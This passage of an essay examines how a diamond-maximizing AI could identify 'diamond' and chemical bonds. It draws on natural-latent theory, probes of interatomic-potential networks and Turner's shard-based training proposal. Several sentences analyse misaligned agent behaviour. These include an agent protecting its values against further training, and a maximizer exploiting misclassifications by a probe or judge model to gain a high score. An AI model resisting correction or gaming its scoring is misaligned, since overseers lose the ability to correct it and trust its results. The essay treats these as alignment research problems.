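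Alternatively, the goal could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The model would then have to distinguish causes from effects. Arbital mentions dynamic Bayesian networks, which specify how each variable at one moment depends on others at the moment before. But a picture has many causes, including the lamp, the lens, the stone and the jeweller who cut it, and cubic zirconia can cause a very similar picture. Arbital also describes a problem it credits to Christiano. If the agent can model distant superintelligences, one of them could decide to simulate many copies of the agent. The most probable cause of what the agent sees would then be whatever that superintelligence chose.

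Both methods are easier if the designers restrict the form of the agent's hypotheses. AIXI-atomic is restricted so severely that its hypotheses cannot describe quantum physics. A milder restriction would require hypotheses in a rich language of objects, causes and categories. The designers would hope that the best predictive hypothesis already contains a category for diamond, in a list they know how to read. However, a flexible language also allows bad hypotheses. A dynamic Bayesian network can imitate any computer with limited memory, so the best hypothesis might be a network that simulates an unreadable program. The proposal therefore depends on whether good predictors tend to form a category for diamond.

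### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a counterpart to one of its own concepts. In their setup, Alice and Bob learn separate models of the same world. Each model explains two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, using latent variables, which the agents don't observe directly. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but their latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, may have nothing obvious in common.

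Each agent's latent must account for everything that links the two observables:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition, called mediation, means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. If X₁ and X₂ are two sets of rolls of the same loaded die, the die's bias is a mediator, because one set helps predict the other only by providing evidence about the bias.

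The other condition, redundancy, requires that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its image in a photograph, since any patch reveals the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable a natural latent if it is redundant across the parts of a system in this way and the parts are approximately independent once its value is known.

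They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses. The exact version has a short proof. Once Bob's latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names.

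Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially explains any link between the two. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be both a function of X₁ alone and a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors. Let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one observable. Both are in bits. Then

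H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where the left side is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same again. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves an uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the result of the first. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

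Temperature is their standard physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any sizeable chunk gives almost the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed motions of atoms in two well-separated chunks are close to independent. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and an agent with a completely different theory of gases would still need something that determines it. The chunks have to be sizeable because, in a simple gas, the kinetic energy of 10¹⁸ atoms gives the temperature to about one part in a billion, but that of ten atoms gives it only to within about 26 percent.

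A natural latent does not always exist. Two observables have an exact one only if some quantity can be calculated from either one alone and the observables are independent once its value is known.

### A crystal's lattice and a single bond

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to crystals or chemical bonds, so the application here goes beyond their paper. Take a piece of pure carbon that is either a single crystal of diamond or a single crystal of graphite, and let X₁ and X₂ be two distant chunks of a thousand atoms each. Either chunk reveals the lattice type, so the lattice type is redundant. (The chunks must contain more than an atom and its four neighbours, which look the same in ordinary and hexagonal diamond.)

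The lattice type is not a complete mediator, however. The two chunks also share a temperature, a pressure and the directions of the crystal's axes, so someone who knows only that the piece is diamond can still learn about one chunk from the other. The natural latent would be all the shared properties together. But the proof requires only that Alice's latent be redundant and that Bob's mediate. So if an agent's latents fully explain why distant parts of the crystal resemble each other, they must also determine whether it is diamond or graphite.

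This result is encouraging for the diamond goal. Even if Bob's model contained no atoms or bonds, the lattice type would still be a function of his latents. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that function, which might be very complicated. It also doesn't single out the lattice type as the property to value, because the direction of the axes is redundant in the same way.

An individual bond cannot be inferred from distant chunks of a gem, because a broken bond in one corner leaves almost no trace in the opposite corner. The same pair of atoms at two different times is a better choice of observables. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever part of a system's state stays the same while the rest is scrambled. Atoms in diamond vibrate about 40,000 times in a nanosecond, so the exact positions of two neighbouring atoms at the start are little help in predicting their exact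 positions at the end, but the two will almost certainly still be neighbours. Neighbours stay well within 2 ångströms of each other and the next-nearest atoms stay well beyond it, so any cut-off near that distance gives the same classification at both times. For ordinary diamond, "these two atoms are bonded" is therefore close to a natural latent.

For propellane, the same reasoning shows that the theorem doesn't determine which bond criterion to use. A propellane molecule remains propellane from one moment to the next, so its identity is redundant over time. So is anything calculated from its identity, including its conflicting scores under the bond-path criterion and the density threshold. Bob's latents must therefore determine both scores, and he can reproduce Alice's answer if she tells him which criterion she uses.

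Exact boundaries are also missing. Suppose a bond is at the point of breaking, with an even chance that it will re-form. The atoms' present arrangement doesn't show which will happen, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether they will be bonded a moment later. This hardly affects the theorem's error terms if such moments are rare. If one observation in a million catches a pair in this condition, the average uncertainty rises by only a millionth of a bit.

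The same averaging makes the guarantee weak for a maximizer. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about all familiar matter but disagree completely about an exotic crystal, and both think they have a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting it. Their disagreement adds only about a billionth of a bit, so their concepts count as almost perfectly translatable. But a maximizer may find that the crystal scores highly and fill the world with it. The measured error is small because it is weighted by the agents' prior expectations, which the maximizer's actions would make wrong.

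*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes an account of how the boundaries of concepts can change, as that of "planet" did when astronomers reclassified Pluto. It treats concepts as parts of a record of experience, and requires that a short program can recover any missing part from the others. New experience goes to whichever concept allows the shorter description of it, so concepts can grow, split or merge. The one-electron bond would be a natural test, with "covalent bond" and "weak interaction" as the candidate concepts for the new molecule. But which description is shorter depends on what else an agent has experienced, and agents would have to approximate the length of the shortest description because it is uncomputable. Hu's account also doesn't address whether the designers of a diamond maximizer would approve of how a boundary might move, which they need to know.

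### Bonds in networks trained on energies

Chemists now use neural networks called machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from the atoms' elements and positions. Researchers train these networks on the results of quantum calculations, without giving them a list of bonds. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a system trained only to predict energies and forces also represents bonds.

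Hattori, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling*, used a network called Allegro, which they set up to calculate the energy as a sum over pairs of nearby atoms:

E = Σ(i<j) Dᵢⱼ

Each Dᵢⱼ depends on the surroundings as well as on the two atoms. The network was trained mainly on drug-like molecules and small pieces of protein. Its pair energies for bonds between hydrogen and carbon, nitrogen or oxygen agreed well with the measured energies needed to break those bonds. The network also distinguished single, double and triple carbon–carbon bonds. A version trained mostly on inorganic solids gave qualitatively similar results for molecules it had never seen.

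This is good evidence that the network learned how strong bonds are, but weaker evidence that it learned which atoms are bonded. Allegro assigned an energy to every pair of atoms within 5.2 ångströms, and Hattori and colleagues used separate software to label the bonds before comparing them. The pair energies were also less orderly where bonds break, and for carbon–nitrogen and carbon–oxygen bonds halfway through a reaction, they remained disorganized as the training set grew. The network's predictions of the energy needed to start a reaction also stopped improving, although adding inorganic solids to the training data reduced the average error from 0.58 to 0.44 electronvolts.

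In *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms*, Shimamura and Nomura (2026), two members of the same team, later found that the result depends on how the network divides up the energy. They let Allegro assign energy to individual atoms as well as to pairs, then compared the results with a quantum-chemical division of the energy based on Bader's atoms. The table gives their figures for parts of one molecule, in electronvolts.

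| Part of the molecule | Quantum-chemical value | Network trained on total energies and forces | Network also trained on atom energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carbon atom | 5.7 | −4.9 | 5.6 |
| Another carbon atom | 16.9 | −5.0 | 16.3 |
| Oxygen atom | 5.8 | −3.3 | 5.9 |
| Carbon–carbon pair | −6.6 | −0.4 | About −6.6 |
| One carbon–nitrogen pair | −13.8 | −0.5 | −12.6 |
| Another carbon–nitrogen pair | −19.4 | −0.6 | −17.2 |

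The network trained only on totals predicted energies and forces about as well as an ordinary Allegro network, but its division of the energy was completely different from the quantum-chemical one. When Shimamura and Nomura also trained a network on the atoms' energies, its pair energies correlated at 0.933 with the quantum-chemical values, even though they never trained it on pair energies. It still often predicted attraction between pairs that repel each other.

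Simple algebra explains why the totals are not enough. If the energy is a sum of atom terms aᵢ and pair terms dᵢⱼ, one can change them to

d′ᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ + cᵢⱼ and a′ᵢ = aᵢ − ½ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

for any symmetrical cᵢⱼ, which can itself depend on the atoms' positions. The total energy doesn't change, so neither do the forces. Allegro's original design removes this particular freedom by leaving out the atom terms, but energy can still move from one pair to another. The agreement that Hattori and colleagues found must therefore come partly from the network's design and from its tendency to learn simple patterns.

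The comparison doesn't refute their finding, because the two studies use different standards, and a network can match one without matching the other. The value of −19.4 electronvolts for one carbon–nitrogen pair is about twice the energy needed to break even a triple bond between those elements. It is the interaction energy between two of Bader's atoms inside the molecule, not the energy needed to separate them and let the pieces relax.

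### Reading bond strengths from the network

A network may also contain information about bonds that its outputs don't show. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that they fit to some known quantity. *In the age of big data and AI* (Al-Fahdi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to two networks and 5,978 non-metallic crystals. The known quantities were a bond strength and a bond order, both calculated from orbitals.

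In Allegro, which has 1,024 internal numbers for each pair of atoms, the probe explained 99 percent of the variation in bond strength and 98 percent of the variation in bond order. In MACE, a network with 256 numbers for each atom and none for pairs, probes explained 95 percent of the variation in each atom's total bond strength and total bond order. Al-Fahdi and colleagues tested the probes on materials whose formulas were not in the fitting data, so the probes could not simply have memorized the answers.

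The scores are impressive, but much of a probe's score comes from separating near pairs from distant ones. The Allegro data include nearly six million pairs up to 6 ångströms apart, an average of about 54 for each atom, and most are not bonded in any ordinary sense. In diamond, an atom has about 160 others within that distance and bonds with only four. Distance doesn't account for the whole result, though. By a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, Allegro's pair energies matched bond strength better (0.82) than distance (0.68).

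For the diamond goal, the more important finding is that one network contains both quantities, so probing it doesn't show which one defines a bond. A probe for electron density might well succeed too. Al-Fahdi and colleagues hold that no bond descriptor is uniquely correct and suggest judging each by how compactly it captures information useful for prediction. The ranking would then depend on which predictions matter, as with Seifert's real patterns.

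Turning a graded measure into a list of bonds also requires choosing a rule for what counts as a bond. Al-Fahdi and colleagues give the example of LaRu₂P₂, a compound of lanthanum, ruthenium and phosphorus that loses its superconductivity under pressure. Chemists attribute the loss to bonds forming between phosphorus atoms, which they expect at distances below about 2.8 ångströms. A standard rule counts two atoms as bonded if their bond strength is at least 10 percent of the highest in the crystal. By that rule, the phosphorus atoms are already bonded at ordinary pressure, when they are 3.0 ångströms apart. A program that uses only geometry finds the expected change near 2.8 ångströms, but most such programs miss the bonds between metal atoms in similar compounds.

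One objection to all these experiments is that the researchers built pairs into the networks. Allegro and MACE both pass information between atoms within a fixed distance, which already resembles a diagram of connections. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed that assumption by training a transformer, the type of network used for language, on atomic coordinates from a large collection of molecules, with no fixed distance or list of neighbours. Its attention scores determine how much each atom's description draws on every other atom's. In the early layers, these scores fell roughly with the square of the distance and dropped off at 6 to 12 ångströms, about the range that designers of other networks choose by hand. Some parts of the network attended to a certain number of nearest atoms, however far away those were.

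So a network can learn from energies and forces that nearby atoms matter most. But 6 ångströms is about four carbon–carbon bond lengths, and Kreiman and colleagues didn't test whether the network distinguished bonded atoms from other nearby ones.

An agent looking for diamond might do better to look for the crystal as a whole. *Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates* (2026) uses materials made only of carbon, which the list of elements can't distinguish. Its tests indicate that MACE's internal numbers still contain geometric information when averaged over a whole structure, but only coarse information. This fits the reasoning about natural latents, which implies that the lattice type should be easier to find than any single bond.

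### Whether different models converge

If networks with different designs represent matter in the same way, a method for finding the concept of diamond in one might work in another. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. It mainly measured whether two models place the same structures close together in their internal representations. Among models that predict the energies of materials, those with smaller errors had representations more similar to the best model's.

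A version of MACE trained on small molecules predicted their energies well but organized the molecules differently from other accurate models. On materials like those in the training data, models trained on the same dataset tended to resemble each other, even when their designs differed. On unfamiliar, larger molecules, nearly all the models for materials made poor predictions and contained much the same limited information. Agreement between models is therefore a poor check on exotic states, since the models may agree only because they all lack the same information.

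Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, reach a less optimistic conclusion. They took four widely applicable potentials and tried to reconstruct each one's internal numbers from another's with a single linear formula. On their error scale, 0 is perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than guessing the average. The mean error was 0.66, so the formula recovered a little over half of the variation. Fitting a separate formula to each small group of similar atoms reduced the mean error to 0.37. Versions of MACE trained on different data were much more alike, with a mean error of 0.31 for a single formula.

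Chorna and colleagues don't find the differences surprising. In principle, a network could store the energy in one of its internal numbers and use the others for unrelated details of the structure.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Edamadaka and colleagues average over all the atoms in a structure and ask which structures are neighbours, while Chorna and colleagues try to recover everything a network encodes about individual atoms. Two models could share a core of useful information and differ in the rest. One would also expect this from natural latents, since the theorem guarantees a translation only for certain latents. Neither study tests the theorem, because neither checks whether any internal quantity satisfies mediation and redundancy.

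Someone who had located bonds in one network could not copy the probe's weights into another, and would have to fit a new probe using the same criterion and the same known crystals. This method is a modern version of Arbital's search program, with examples in place of the written description. It works as long as the examples remain trustworthy after the agent has changed its model.

### From a representation to a goal

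A potential can represent bonds without having the goal of making them. It predicts energies, and its users decide what to do with the predictions. To give an agent the diamond goal, the designers would have to connect the representation of bonds to the agent's choices.

They could do this by hand, using a probe. If xᵢⱼ is the list of internal numbers for atoms i and j, and w and b are the fitted weights and constant, the agent could set

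nᵢ = number of carbon atoms j for which w·xᵢⱼ + b is above a threshold

and maximize the diamond score as before. The agent would then be maximizing the probe's verdict. A probe that is 99 percent accurate on known crystals may be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones, and a maximizer will look for arrangements that the probe misclassifies in its favour.

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed creating the connection through training. The agent would first learn to predict a large amount of varied data, and should form a concept of diamond in the process without anyone defining the word. Its trainers would then reward it for reaching diamonds, and later for obtaining them in ways that required more planning. Turner expects rewards to strengthen whatever thoughts led to the successful action. If those thoughts involved the concept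 of diamond, the agent should develop a lasting tendency, which he calls a shard, to seek diamonds. Once the agent understood that further training could change its values, it would have a reason to protect them.

Under this plan, the designers don't have to write a bond criterion or find the concept themselves, because the training process makes the connection. The agent would also be less likely to search for extreme cases, because it would have several competing tendencies rather than a single score to maximize.

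Nate Soares of MIRI replied that month with several objections. He argued that training an agent only on tasks about approaching diamonds would produce a simple robot that moves towards diamonds and never learns to think. If the tasks are hard enough to require thinking, he argued, the rewards will also strengthen goals unrelated to diamond, such as understanding the world. Even the part of the agent that cares about something like diamond might care about glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond. Soares also doubted that the intended goal would survive once the agent could examine its values and resolve the conflicts between them.

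The objection about similar goals is the strongest, because it applies even if the agent's concept of diamond is perfect. An agent can represent "diamond", "glittering stone" and "being close to a diamond" equally well, and in a room with a gem on a table all three goals lead to the same action. The trainers could distinguish some of these goals by including dull industrial diamonds, glass imitations and diamonds sealed in boxes, but each test excludes only the alternatives that someone has thought of. No realistic set of training tasks would reward the agent for making or avoiding propellane, so training would determine how it treats disputed bonds only by accident.

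Soares's claim about intelligence is less convincing. In Turner's plan, the agent learns much of what it knows through prediction, before the rewards begin, so the diamond tasks don't have to teach it everything. Soares's doubt about what happens when the agent revises its values is harder to answer, since an agent's wish to protect its values helps only if those values are already right.

### Whether language models already have the concept

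One can also argue that the problem of finding the concept has largely disappeared. Current language models use the word "diamond" correctly, can explain how diamond differs from graphite and cubic zirconia, and can describe the dispute about propellane. Designers could tell an agent built on such a model in English to make diamond, and leave it to work out what they meant.

Some evidence suggests that these models' knowledge goes beyond skill with language. Edamadaka and colleagues included three language models in their comparison and gave them molecules as SMILES strings, a notation in which neopentane is CC(C)(C)C. The language models' internal numbers resembled those of specialized chemistry models that read the same notation, and both sets of numbers resembled those of interatomic potentials to about the same degree.

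This doesn't show that the language models could find bonds in a physical state. A SMILES string already specifies which atoms are connected, and whoever writes the string for propellane has to decide whether to include the central bond. An agent with a quantum model of the world would have to produce the list of bonds itself.

The argument is still right about ordinary diamond. An agent that can read chemistry textbooks, examine samples and ask questions doesn't need a hand-written search for atoms with six protons and four neighbours. A language model has seen far more uses of "diamond" than the handful of examples from which babies learn a new word. Wentworth and Lorell infer from this fast learning that babies must have picked out most of the possible meanings beforehand.

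Disputed cases are harder. If someone asks a language model whether propellane's central atoms are bonded, a good answer describes the dispute, but a maximizer needs a number. The designers could have the model answer yes or no, but its answer might depend on how they worded the question.

Knowing what people mean by "diamond" is also different from trying to make it, just as a model can describe a thief's goal without adopting it. If the designers use the model's judgement as a score, the agent's goal becomes a high score, which it might get with a material, or a description of one, that the model wrongly classifies as diamond. If they instead train the agent to do what its users intend, it has a reason to investigate what they mean by "diamond". Such an agent would ask them before making a strange crystal, while an agent that wanted only a high score would ask only if the answer could raise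 it.
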